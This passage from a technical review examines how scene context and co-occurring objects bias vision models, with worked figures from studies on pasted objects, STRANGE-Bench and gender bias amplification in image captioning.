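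These figures are less precise than they look. Neighbouring positions give almost identical pictures, so the effective sample size is closer to 29 than to many thousands. The paper also describes the threshold in two ways. Under the formula, a picture with four detections scores 0.75 if one label changes, so it counts as unaffected at a threshold of 0.5. The results caption instead describes the threshold as the smallest overlap at which two boxes match, which would make the same picture count as affected.

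The experiment also has no control in which the pasted object suits the scene, so it shows that adding an object can disturb the detection of others, but not that the object has to be out of place. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, provide some evidence that objects that suit the scene can also disturb detection. They inserted objects closely related to the scene, without overlapping existing ones, and checked whether the other detections stayed the same. Across eight detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, they found 38,345 errors in 292,206 pictures, or about 13%. They chose positions likely to cause errors, so this is not the rate for random positions.

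### Proposed mechanisms

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several ways in which a pasted object could have these effects.

The first is the size of receptive fields. A convolutional detector judges an object from values computed in its later layers, and each value depends on a patch of the picture called its receptive field. This patch can extend far beyond the object's box, so a change outside the box can alter the value.

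Pooling over rectangles also mixes in pixels from outside the object. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose boxes, then summarise each box by keeping the largest value in each part of it, so the summary includes whatever lies behind or in front of the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues call these two effects feature interference and think it may be the root cause of most of what they saw.

Another possible explanation is non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step that keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. If the pasted object hides a chair, the chair's box disappears, and a couch box that it had suppressed may return. That box may then suppress another, so the effect can spread. But such a chain normally starts with the pasted object overlapping another object, so it probably doesn't explain the 4.5%.

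Pasting itself may also cause errors, because it leaves abrupt edges unlike those in the training photographs. Convolutional networks also reduce the resolution of their internal feature maps from layer to layer, which makes their output sensitive to shifts of a few pixels. That could explain why detections appear and disappear as the pasted object moves across the scene.

The last proposed explanation is that detectors learn which objects tend to appear together. A detector may never have been trained on a picture containing both an elephant and a book, so the presence of one may lower its confidence in the other. In one test picture, a detector reported a person near the pasted keyboard. This explanation is compatible with large receptive fields, which would let the keyboard affect detections elsewhere in the picture. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, researchers would have to paste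 fitting and unfitting objects of similar size at the same positions.

### The cat that became a zebra

To demonstrate feature interference, the researchers took a picture in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, then removed the surroundings in stages.

| Change to the picture | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Zebra |
| Everything outside the box black | Zebra |
| Everything except the cat black | Cat |
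| Random noise added outside the box | Dog |

The second row shows that the pixels inside the box were enough to cause the mistake. The third shows that the mistake depended on some pixels in the box that were not part of the cat. YOLOv3 classifies an object from a single grid cell instead of pooling over the object's box, so the wrong information probably entered through that cell's receptive field.

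The last row shows that pixels outside the box can also change the label. It does not show that they contributed to the original mistake, which remained when they were blacked out. The result also comes from a single picture, and noise is very different from a real background.

### Are pasted pictures too artificial?

A detector may fail the elephant test because the picture looks unnatural, whatever the object is. As a partial check, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to another place in the same photograph, which keeps the lighting and camera the same and adds no new category. Detections still changed in the four randomly chosen pictures they show. For example, the detector labelled a cow's foot a remote control when the foot was near a television.

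This test shows that the errors can occur without an unfamiliar pair of categories. It is weaker evidence about whether the artificial editing causes them, because the copies still have sharp edges, cover other objects and appear in odd places. The researchers also give no error rates for this test.

Researchers can avoid pasting by using photographs of objects that really are out of place. *Context models and out-of-context objects* (Choi, Torralba and Willsky, 2012) used such images, and the later UnRel dataset contains photographs of unusual relations between objects. But like the photographs of cows on beaches, these normally have no matching picture of the same object in its usual place, so neither set directly resolves the objection.

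Larger collections of ordinary photographs at least allow comparisons of averages. Gairola and colleagues found the gaps between usual and unusual neighbours in unedited COCO pictures, so pasting cannot have caused those gaps. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) sorted 36,335 objects in COCO photographs by how strongly their category goes with the type of scene, again using NPMI. Five detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the worst-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8 to 23% more in the best-fitting fifth, so a more typical scene did not always help. The groups contain different objects, which may explain part of both results.

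### Do newer detectors have the same problem?

Many newer detectors use transformers. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the first of these, DETR, and suggests that it probably does well on large objects because it uses information from the whole picture. DETR also does without non-maximum suppression, which removes one of the proposed mechanisms, but it lets distant objects influence each other even more directly.

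An exact repeat of the elephant test on these detectors is hard to find. In *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) put stickers designed to mislead detectors at random places on 128 COCO pictures. They report that stickers that overlapped nothing did not affect DETR's other detections, but they give no separate rates for overlapping and non-overlapping stickers. Even if no sticker had overlapped anything, an effect as rare as 4.5% would have appeared in only about six of the 128 pictures.

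Zlotnikov and colleagues ran a larger test in which they moved one object within its own photograph instead of adding a foreign one. They filled the hole by inpainting and allowed only positions where the object overlapped no other labelled object. In a separate test, they pasted single objects onto new natural backgrounds. The table shows the change in the number of test objects that each detector missed. The last three detectors are transformers.

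| Detector | Moved within its photograph | On a new background |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +40.7% | +227.1% |
| YOLO26M | −0.2% | +158.6% |
| Deformable DETR | +8.9% | +90.2% |
| D-FINE | +20.7% | +151.5% |
| RF-DETR | +12.0% | +183.9% |

These increases are relative to the number of objects each detector missed at first. If Faster R-CNN had missed 10 objects in 100, a 227% increase would bring the total to about 33. The results still show that transformers have not solved the problem of missed objects. YOLO26M also works without non-maximum suppression, so the failures on new backgrounds can occur without that step.

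The evidence for an effect on distant objects is weaker. Moving one object raised the number of misses across the whole picture by 1.9 to 8.2%, but this total includes misses of the moved object.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested the effect of paste edges by comparing five ways of blending 1,079 objects into 30 backgrounds each, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing of edges and brightness. Poorly fitting backgrounds led to more misses with every method, though the size of the effect varied. In another analysis, they measured the share of objects for which a detector produced at least one well-placed box, even with a confidence as low as 0.01. Compared with the original photographs, this share fell by 22.5% on the worst-fitting fifth of backgrounds and by only 3.6% on the middle fifth. Both groups consist of pasted pictures, so artificial edges alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

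When the detector still drew a well-placed box around an object, its confidence fell by only about 3% on the worst backgrounds. Lowering its confidence threshold would therefore recover some of the missed objects, but not most.

### Finding the object that does not belong

Context can also help a program flag misplaced objects. Choi and colleagues proposed flagging them as a test of how well a program understands scenes. They drew on Biederman's work on human vision to describe four kinds of violation: an object may float without support, appear in an unlikely scene, be in the wrong position, or be the wrong size.

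The model by Choi and colleagues has two parts. The first learns which of 107 object categories appear together, using hidden variables that often represent scenes such as kitchens or streets. It needs these variables because considering only pairs of objects can be misleading. For example, a toilet often appears with a sink, but is much less likely to be there if the scene also contains a refrigerator. The second part estimates which object rests on which by checking whether the bottom edge of one object's bounding box lies inside another's. Choi and colleagues found that this information about physical support helped with both ordinary recognition and finding misplaced objects.

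Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, compared two predictions for each object. One classifier sees only the contents of the object's box. A second network also uses the labels, positions and sizes of the neighbouring objects. If the two disagree strongly, the program flags the object. It measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities $p$ and $q$:

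$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The sum runs over all classes $c$. Suppose the first classifier gives "elephant" 0.9 and "couch" 0.1, but the network that uses the living room as context gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 1.76. If the second network had given 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence would be about 0.02.

Acharya and colleagues made 106,036 test pictures by pasting objects into COCO photographs. In about two-thirds, the object's category did not suit the scene, and in the others the object was two to five times its original size. They also used synthetic pictures of rooms from an earlier study. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen misplaced object a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

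| Method | Pasted COCO pictures | Synthetic rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, with true boxes and labels | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| Disagreement, with true boxes only | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Disagreement, with neither | 0.771 | not reported |
| Low confidence of an ordinary classifier | 0.043 | 0.402 |

The 0.980 is a poor guide to practical use, where a program must find and name the objects itself. The 0.043 in the last row is another reason for doubt, because it means that the classifier was nearly always more confident about the pasted objects than about the others. Flagging objects with high confidence instead would score 0.957, almost as good as the full method, without using any information about context. The classifier was probably more confident about pasted objects because they are often large and unobstructed, while many ordinary COCO objects are small or half hidden.

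The labels are also crude because Acharya and colleagues counted all animals indoors and all food outdoors as out of place, including a cat in a living room and a sandwich in a park.

The results show that context can help a network recognize ordinary objects but hurt its recognition of misplaced ones. Adding the part of the network that models context raised its accuracy on ordinary objects from 77% to 98%, but lowered it on misplaced objects from 69% to 30%. The drop is useful for this task because the wrong label reveals the misplaced object, though in an ordinary detector that label would just be a mistake.

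More recent test pictures avoid some of the problems of pasting. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used inpainting to replace objects in COCO photographs, producing 97,722 pictures. A vision-language model then judged whether each new object suited its scene, so a tested model's score on this set partly measures its agreement with the vision-language model.

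## How do objects that usually appear together bias recognition?

Skis usually appear with a person. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) counted how often this happens in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surfaces such as road and ceiling. Skis appeared with a person in 2,209 pictures and without one in only 29.

A multi-label classifier learns from pictures labeled only with the categories they contain. The label "person, skis" does not indicate which pixels are the skis. A person crouching in ski clothes on snow is an excellent cue for skis, although a person alone is a poor one because many COCO photographs show people without skis. A classifier that relied on the pose, clothes and snow would make few training errors, because few training pictures show skis on their own.

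Objects may also look different when they appear alone than when they appear with their usual companions. Singh and colleagues point out that pictures of skateboards with riders have similar viewpoints, while those of skateboards alone vary more. A model could therefore fail on a lone skateboard because the rider is missing, or because few training images show a board from that angle.

### A bias score for pairs of categories

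To find the categories that depend most on a companion, Singh and colleagues compared a trained classifier's confidence with and without it:

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average } \hat{p}(b) \text{ over pictures with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average } \hat{p}(b) \text{ over pictures with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

Here $\hat{p}(b)$ is the classifier's probability that the picture contains $b$. If it averages 0.80 for pictures of skis with a person and 0.35 for pictures of skis without one, the score is about 2.3. A score of 1 would mean the person makes no difference. Swapping the two objects can change the score, because the classifier may rely on a person to recognize skis without relying on skis to recognize a person.

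The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the training pictures and calculated the scores on the other 20%. For each object category, they considered only companions that appeared in at least 20% of its pictures and kept the one with the highest score. They selected the 20 categories with the highest scores. In nine of these, the companion is a person. The other pairs include keyboard with mouse, microwave with oven, and bus with road.

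The table shows results on the test pictures for seven of the 20. Average precision measures how well the classifier's scores for a category rank pictures containing the object above those without it. It is 100 if every picture containing the object ranks ahead of all the others.

| Object | Companion | Bias score | Average precision, together | Average precision, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
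| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
| Baseball glove | Person | 339.15 | 91.0 | 12.3 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 4.15 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Keyboard | Mouse | 2.25 | 85.0 | 44.6 |
| Bus | Road | 1.94 | 86.0 | 40.7 |
| Toaster | Ceiling | 3.70 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Mean of all 20 | | | 66.2 | 24.5 |

The score and the loss of precision often don't match. Skis have the largest loss but only the tenth-highest score, and precision for toasters was slightly higher without the object they usually appear with. The baseball glove's score of 339 is so high mostly because its denominator is close to zero. The 20 categories were also chosen as the worst cases, so their average loss of about 42 points does not describe the other 60 categories.

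Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment because the original code was not available. On the original 20 pairs, their classifier scored 65.0 when the two objects appeared together and 23.9 when one appeared alone, close to the published results. When they used their own classifier to choose the most biased categories, 18 of the 20 matched the original list, but only 10 of 20 matched on a dataset of clothing attributes. Some variation is expected because the bias score depends on the particular trained model as well as on how often the categories appear together.

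### How much of the loss comes from the missing companion?

The figures for skis exaggerate the effect of the missing skier. Kim and colleagues report that the test set contains 984 pictures of skis with a person and only 9 of skis alone. Each test mixes one of these groups with the same 39,511 pictures without skis, so the 9 are much harder to rank at the top.

Average precision would be much lower for skis alone than for skis with a skier even if a classifier recognised both equally well, because far fewer pictures show skis alone. Suppose that, at some threshold, it finds half of the ski pictures in each group and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other pictures, or about 40. With a skier present, about 492 of its 532 detections would be right, a precision of 92%. For skis alone, 4 or 5 of about 44 would be right, a precision of 10%.

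The bias score avoids this problem because it uses only pictures that contain the object. By that measure, the classifier was 2.28 times as confident about skis when a person was present. The effect is still large, but the figure is rough because a fifth of 29 training pictures is only about six.

Other results suggest that the effect is real. A modified training method raised average precision for skis alone from 2.8 to 27.0 on the same test pictures, so the small number of these pictures cannot fully explain the low score. For clothing attributes, Singh and colleagues measured how often the correct attribute was among the classifier's top three guesses, which does not depend on the number of other pictures. For the 20 most biased attributes, it was among the top three 17.8% of the time when its usual companion was present and 4.9% when the companion was absent.

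They also changed the share of training pictures in which an object appeared without its companion, keeping the total number of pictures constant for each of the 20 object categories. The ordinary classifier recognised lone objects better when that share was higher. This is good evidence that the training pictures caused its difficulty with lone objects, although a higher share also gave the model more views of them.

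Researchers can test whether a model relies on a skier to recognize skis by editing the skier out of the photograph. The skis keep their size, angle and lighting, so any loss of confidence must come from removing the skier or from traces left by the editing. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz used this approach in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2019), removing context objects from images and measuring how the models' output changed.

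### Several objects but only one correct answer

Datasets with one label per picture have a related problem. A photograph of a desk may show a desktop computer, a monitor and a keyboard, all of them ImageNet classes, but ImageNet counts only one as correct. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 validation pictures to study such cases.

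The researchers used the predictions of six models to propose labels for each picture. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. Otherwise, five people judged whether each proposed object was present, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the researchers discarded the remaining pictures. About 29% of the relabelled pictures contained several objects or an object with more than one equivalent label, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

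Beyer and colleagues then asked how often a model should be able to guess the original label. Suppose raters accept desktop computer, monitor, keyboard and desk for a picture, and ImageNet's makers had picked one of the four at random. No model could expect to guess their choice more than a quarter of the time. The researchers averaged these chances over the pictures in each class to get the highest accuracy to expect from a model that doesn't know how ImageNet's makers chose labels.

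| ImageNet class | Ceiling | Noisy Student, a top model of the time | VGG16, an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 97.6% | 78.6% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 93.2% | 70.5% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 100.0% | 72.0% |

Of the pictures labelled "desktop computer", 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Noisy Student still gave the original label 71.1% of the time.

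A high score on one class does not prove much, because a model that answered "desktop computer" for every desk would score 100% on that class and fail on monitors and keyboards. Over many classes, such gains and losses would cancel, so Beyer and colleagues compared accuracies across 253 ambiguous classes, leaving out closely related animals because raters often confused them. They sorted the class accuracies and found that the best models were above the ceiling throughout, so favouring a few classes cannot explain the models' scores.

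The models must have learned something about the labelling process. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked people whether that class was present. A search for "desktop computer" probably returns more pictures of whole workstations, while a search for "monitor" returns more close-ups of screens. A model could use the framing and the neighbouring objects to predict which search produced the picture.

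This differs from failing to recognize skis when no skier is present, because every accepted answer names something in the picture. A user might prefer "desktop computer" as a description of the whole workstation. But the learned labelling habits make ImageNet accuracy overstate how well models recognize objects. Among the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, an extra point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with about 0.86 extra points on the new labels for the weaker half, but only 0.51 for the stronger half.

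### Usual and unusual neighbours in COCO

These experiments used convolutional networks and other models available by 2020. Gairola and colleagues tested whether newer models still rely on objects that usually appear together. They identified these objects using normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is 0 when two categories appear together as often as chance predicts. If two categories each appear in 100 of 1,000 photographs, they would appear together in 10 by chance. If they appear together in 22, their NPMI is about 0.21; if they appear together in 3, it is about −0.21.

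The researchers calculated NPMI for every pair of COCO's 80 object categories, using 117,266 training pictures. For each category, called the anchor, they classed the 20% of possible partners with the highest NPMI as typical and the 20% with the lowest as atypical. They required pairs to appear together often enough to make the ranking usable.

They then sorted COCO's validation pictures into typical and atypical sets. A picture of a toaster, for instance, went into the typical set if it also contained at least one typical partner and no atypical one, and into the atypical set if the reverse was true. Typical pictures were far more common, so the researchers sampled them to roughly match the number of atypical pictures for each anchor. This avoids most of the imbalance in the ski test. The final sets had 465 typical and 389 atypical pictures and covered 64 anchors. The average NPMI of the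 partners was 0.21 in the typical set and −0.23 in the atypical one.

The typicality gap is a model's score on the typical set minus its score on the atypical set.

| Model | How it learned | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Boxes and labels | Average precision | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L | Boxes and labels | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Boxes and text | Average precision | 6.3 |
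| DINOv3, linear probe | Images without labels, then a final layer with labels | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | Average precision | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | Average precision | 11.0 |

A linear probe leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a final layer to name the categories. F1 combines precision and recall, and here a category counts as reported if its score is at least 0.5. Because the measures and tasks differ, the table does not show that OpenCLIP depends on neighbours twice as much as the larger Co-DINO. LLaVA-OneVision, which answers in words and represents a fifth model family, also had a gap.

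The gap might partly reflect peculiarities of COCO, which supplied both the pictures and the definition of unusual neighbours. To check, Gairola and colleagues re-sorted the COCO pictures using NPMI from Objects365, which has 1.7 million training pictures. The gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points in the models they checked, but none disappeared.

### STRANGE-Bench

Natural photographs cannot provide every combination of objects. In COCO, about 16% of category pairs never appear together in the training pictures, and 49% never do in the validation pictures. Gairola and colleagues therefore made STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 synthetic scenes. Each scene contains an anchor object and up to five partners, which are typical, atypical, or drawn mainly from categories that never appear with the anchor in COCO's training set.

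For each scene, a program chose the categories, and a planner, usually a language model, arranged them in a layout and wrote a caption. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced a picture from the caption, then another model, SAM3, located each object. If SAM3 could not find them all, the researchers generated the scene again, with at most three attempts in total. They also used detectors to reject scenes with unwanted objects. After these checks and after the researchers cut the typical and atypical groups to equal size, about 45% of the planned scenes remained.

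For each number of partners from one to five, objects in the typical and atypical scenes had nearly the same average position, and their median sizes differed by at most 0.66% of the image area. Unusually small objects are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in the table below. When an object has no partners, only the background makes the scene typical or atypical.

| Partners in the scene | Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | Grounding DINO | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
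|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 40.6 |

Fine-tuning means training the whole network further, in this case on COCO. With four partner objects, the fine-tuned DINOv3 scored 88.6 on typical scenes and 48.0 on atypical ones. The linear probe's gap between typical and atypical scenes rose from 10.8 points with no partner objects to 37.2 with four. Unusual partner objects greatly lowered the fine-tuned network's score, while an unusual background alone did not, so a test that changed only backgrounds would have missed this model's problem.

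Detectors had much smaller gaps, perhaps because their training includes boxes that show where each object is. The choice of measure may also explain part of the difference. If an object's score falls below the detection threshold, for example from 0.55 to 0.45, it counts as missed under F1, while average precision may hardly change if the object still ranks above most false reports. Grounding DINO also had an advantage because the researchers used it to reject scenes with unwanted objects, so the test may be missing some scenes in which it would have reported an object that usually appears there but was absent.

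Gairola and colleagues also tested whether unusual arrangements affect recognition. They used COCO to find pairs of objects that nearly always have the same layout, such as a rider above a horse, and compared how well the linear probe recognised these and pairs whose layouts vary more. STRANGE-Bench arranges objects without regard to their usual layouts, so a model that relied on those layouts should do worse on the fixed pairs. But the probe recognised 81.0% of the anchors in the pairs with the most fixed layouts and 71.4% in those with the most varied ones. The correlation between how fixed a pair's layout was and how well the probe recognised its anchor was too weak to rule out chance, and the test did not compare the same pair in two arrangements.

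### Could people recognise the objects?

An image generator may draw objects badly when asked for a strange combination, such as a giraffe beside a toaster. A model might then fail to recognise the giraffe because it is malformed, rather than because of the toaster. To check for this, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list every category they could identify in 100 scenes with the anchor object alone and 100 scenes that paired it with objects it never appears with in COCO. The table shows how often people and a fine-tuned DINOv3 reported the anchor.

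| | Anchor alone | With never-seen partners | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | −1.0 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 67.0% | −31.0 |

People clearly recognised the objects, so serious drawing errors cannot explain the model's result. Subtler defects could, since people may recognise a slightly distorted giraffe without noticing the distortion. But other versions of DINOv3, trained on pictures with objects pasted into them, lost only 3 or 4 points on the same test, so the scenes evidently contained enough information for a network of the same design to recognise the anchors.

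The comparison changes the number of objects as well as how familiar their combination is. The number probably matters little, because in the main test the fine-tuned model's score fell only from 91.3 with no partner objects to 89.2 with two typical ones.

The raters saw an early version of STRANGE-Bench, which had looser checks than the final one. In a separate study, raters judged the picture quality of 330 scenes from that version by four criteria. When typical and atypical scenes had equal numbers of partners, their pass rates differed by 2.2 points on average, and neither kind consistently passed more often. Scenes from a second image generator also showed gaps, but that generator was a smaller version of the first, so the two may share defects.

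### More data and larger networks

The models in the survey differ in both size and training data. In an appendix, Gairola and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing average gaps on STRANGE-Bench for scenes with zero to four partners.

| Comparison | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million training images → OpenCLIP, 2 billion | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| DINO, ImageNet → DINOv2, 142 million images → DINOv3, 1.7 billion | 19.3 → 21.5 → 23.9 |
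| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 → ViT-H/14 | 16.5 → 11.0 |
| DINOv3, smallest (ViT-S) → largest tested (ViT-H+) | 28.1 → 19.8 |

The models trained on more images had wider gaps, while the larger networks had narrower ones. More photographs from the same kind of source may repeat the same combinations of objects. However, the comparison does not show that extra data caused the wider gaps, because CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained on different image collections and each version of DINO also changed the training method.

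The result for larger networks is clearer for DINOv3 than for OpenCLIP, because OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 is larger than its ViT-B/32 and also divides each picture into smaller patches, which lets it use finer detail. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 has smaller patches than ViT-B/32 but about the same number of parameters, and its gap is 14.7 points. Smaller patches may therefore account for about 1.8 of the 5.5 points of improvement.

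### Could size or difficulty explain the gaps in natural photographs?

Gairola and colleagues matched the natural COCO sets by number of pictures but not by object size or visibility. A microwave that appears with unusual objects may be smaller or more obstructed than one in a kitchen photograph, so a detector could do worse on it even if it ignored the other objects.

The gap does not grow steadily as the definitions of typical and atypical become stricter, which is one reason to suspect such differences. A Co-DINO with standard training had the following gaps.

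| Share of partners in each group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2 |
| 40% | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 4.9 |

The strictest definition of "atypical" gives one of the smallest gaps, but it should give one of the largest if unusual neighbours were the main cause. The five versions cover different pictures and anchors, and the samples are small. In the 20% version used for the main results, 28 of the 64 anchors had fewer than three atypical pictures. The gap was positive in all five versions, but its size depends heavily on the cutoff.

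A larger test used about 4,000 typical and 4,000 atypical pictures from Objects365, which reduces the problem of small samples. With object pairs ranked by their NPMI in Objects365, the gaps between typical and atypical pictures were 4.6 points for Co-DINO, 3.5 for Grounding DINO and 7.9 for a fine-tuned DINOv3. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, but the two sets of pictures may still differ in difficulty.

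When Gairola and colleagues retrained Co-DINO on more unusual combinations, its average gap fell from 6.3 to 1.0 points on STRANGE-Bench's synthetic images, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 on the COCO photographs. For DINOv3, the STRANGE-Bench gap disappeared, while the COCO gap fell from 5.5 to 3.9. One possible explanation is that much of the COCO gap comes from smaller or less visible objects. Another is that the retraining helped mainly with synthetic images, because it included scenes from the generator used for STRANGE-Bench.

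The synthetic scenes therefore give stronger evidence that unusual neighbours can cause failures, while the COCO gaps are a poor estimate of how much such neighbours reduce accuracy in ordinary photographs. Researchers could improve that estimate by matching the natural objects on size and visibility, or by removing the neighbours from each photograph and testing the same object again.

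## How does scene context distort predictions about gender and other personal attributes?

Skis in a photograph can affect a model's predictions about the skier, just as the skier can help the model recognise the skis. People in photographs are often small, turned away or wrapped in winter clothes, so a model predicting their gender may rely on the objects around them.

### From 66% women to 84%

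In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured this effect on two image collections. imSitu labels each photograph with an activity, such as cooking, and with the person doing it. COCO has no gender labels, so they searched its captions for "man" and "woman" and dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both. For each collection, they trained a model to predict gender together with the activity or objects.

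Their bias score for an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$ is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of pictures with both. Women were the cooks in 66% of the cooking pictures used for training, so the score for cooking and women was 0.66. In the model's predictions for new pictures, it was 0.84. The difference, 0.18, is the bias amplification for cooking, meaning that the association is stronger in the predictions than in the training data.

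To get an average, Zhao and colleagues took the gender with a training score above one half for each activity or object:

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/2}\bigl(\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\bigr)$$

Here $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the score in the predictions, and $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects. Cooking is an extreme case. The average amplification for imSitu was 0.050 on the development set, and fewer than half of the 212 activities showed any.

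A model can amplify a bias by making its best guess each time. Suppose 66 of 100 cooks are women, and half of each gender are too blurred to judge. A model that is right about the clear half and answers "woman" for the whole blurred half will report 83 women and make 17 mistakes. If it answered "man" at random for a third of the blurred half, its totals would be close to the truth, but it would make about 22 mistakes. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) analyses a simpler case with two classes of unequal size, and shows that even the best possible classifier may over-predict the larger class if the features separate the classes less well than the class frequencies do.

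### Restoring the proportions

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a corpus-level constraint, which applies to the predictions for a whole test set rather than to single pictures. For each activity or object, the predicted share of men must stay within 0.05 of the share in the training data. The program first labels every picture as usual and checks the shares. If it has labeled too many cooks as women, for example, it penalizes the combination of "woman" and "cooking" and labels the pictures again. It repeats this up to 100 times. The labels most likely to change are those for which the model's scores for "man" and "woman" were close.

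On test pictures, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu (a 40.5% drop) and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO (a 47.5% drop), with almost no loss of accuracy. The program often failed to meet the constraint. In the cooking example, the share of women fell only from 84% to 80%, although the limit was 71%.

The method also needs all the test pictures at once and assumes they have the same proportions as the training pictures. It doesn't make the model better at recognizing who is cooking, so it can correct the total while still mislabelling individuals.

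### Captions that guess from the scene

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, tried to change the evidence that a captioning model uses. Their model, Equalizer, adds two penalties to ordinary caption training. For a picture $I$ whose caption says "woman", and a copy $I'$ with the person painted over in the picture's average colour, the penalties are

$$\bigl|\,p(\text{woman}\mid I') - p(\text{man}\mid I')\,\bigr| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p(\text{man}\mid I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid I)+\epsilon}$$

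where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty is smallest when the model finds both words equally likely after the person has disappeared, so it discourages guessing from a kitchen or a snowboard. The second rewards a clear preference for the right word when the person is visible. Together they reward the model for taking its evidence from the person. Neither forces it to choose a gender. If the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the second penalty is a modest 0.4.

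The test pictures showed about three times as many men as women. The table compares Equalizer with the same captioning model trained normally.

| Pictures of | Model | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gendered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Ordinary | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women | Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Men | Ordinary | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men | Equalizer | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

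Equalizer made far fewer mistakes about women than the ordinary model, partly because it used neutral words more often. It was also more accurate when it described a woman with a gendered word, choosing the wrong gender about 18% of the time, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. For men, it mostly replaced correct gendered words with neutral ones. Training the ordinary model on equal numbers of men and women had almost no effect on its overall error rate.

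Burns and colleagues also tested which parts of a picture most influenced the gendered word, by covering one small square at a time and recording how much the word's probability fell. For "man", the most influential square was on a person in 40.4% of pictures with the ordinary model and 51.1% with Equalizer, compared with 17.5% for a square chosen at random. Equalizer's strongest evidence was therefore outside the person in nearly half the pictures of men. With the person painted over, Equalizer still wrote male words about twice as often as female ones.

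Equalizer's overall error rate was 7.0%, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary model. A version without the penalty for guessing from the scene had an error rate of 7.6%, so the penalty was not the main source of the improvement.

### Balanced data, unbalanced predictions

Both of these studies used models that learned to predict gender as part of their task. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that only names objects or activities also reveals the gender of the person in the picture. They trained a second network, the attacker, to guess gender from the first model's outputs without seeing the picture. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

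For comparison, the researchers trained attackers on the correct labels, because a label such as "handbag" is itself a clue to gender. They also added random errors to these labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model. Amplification is the attacker's accuracy on the model's outputs minus its accuracy on the labels with added errors. The researchers then repeated the test after discarding pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

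| | Correct labels | Model outputs | Spoiled labels | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

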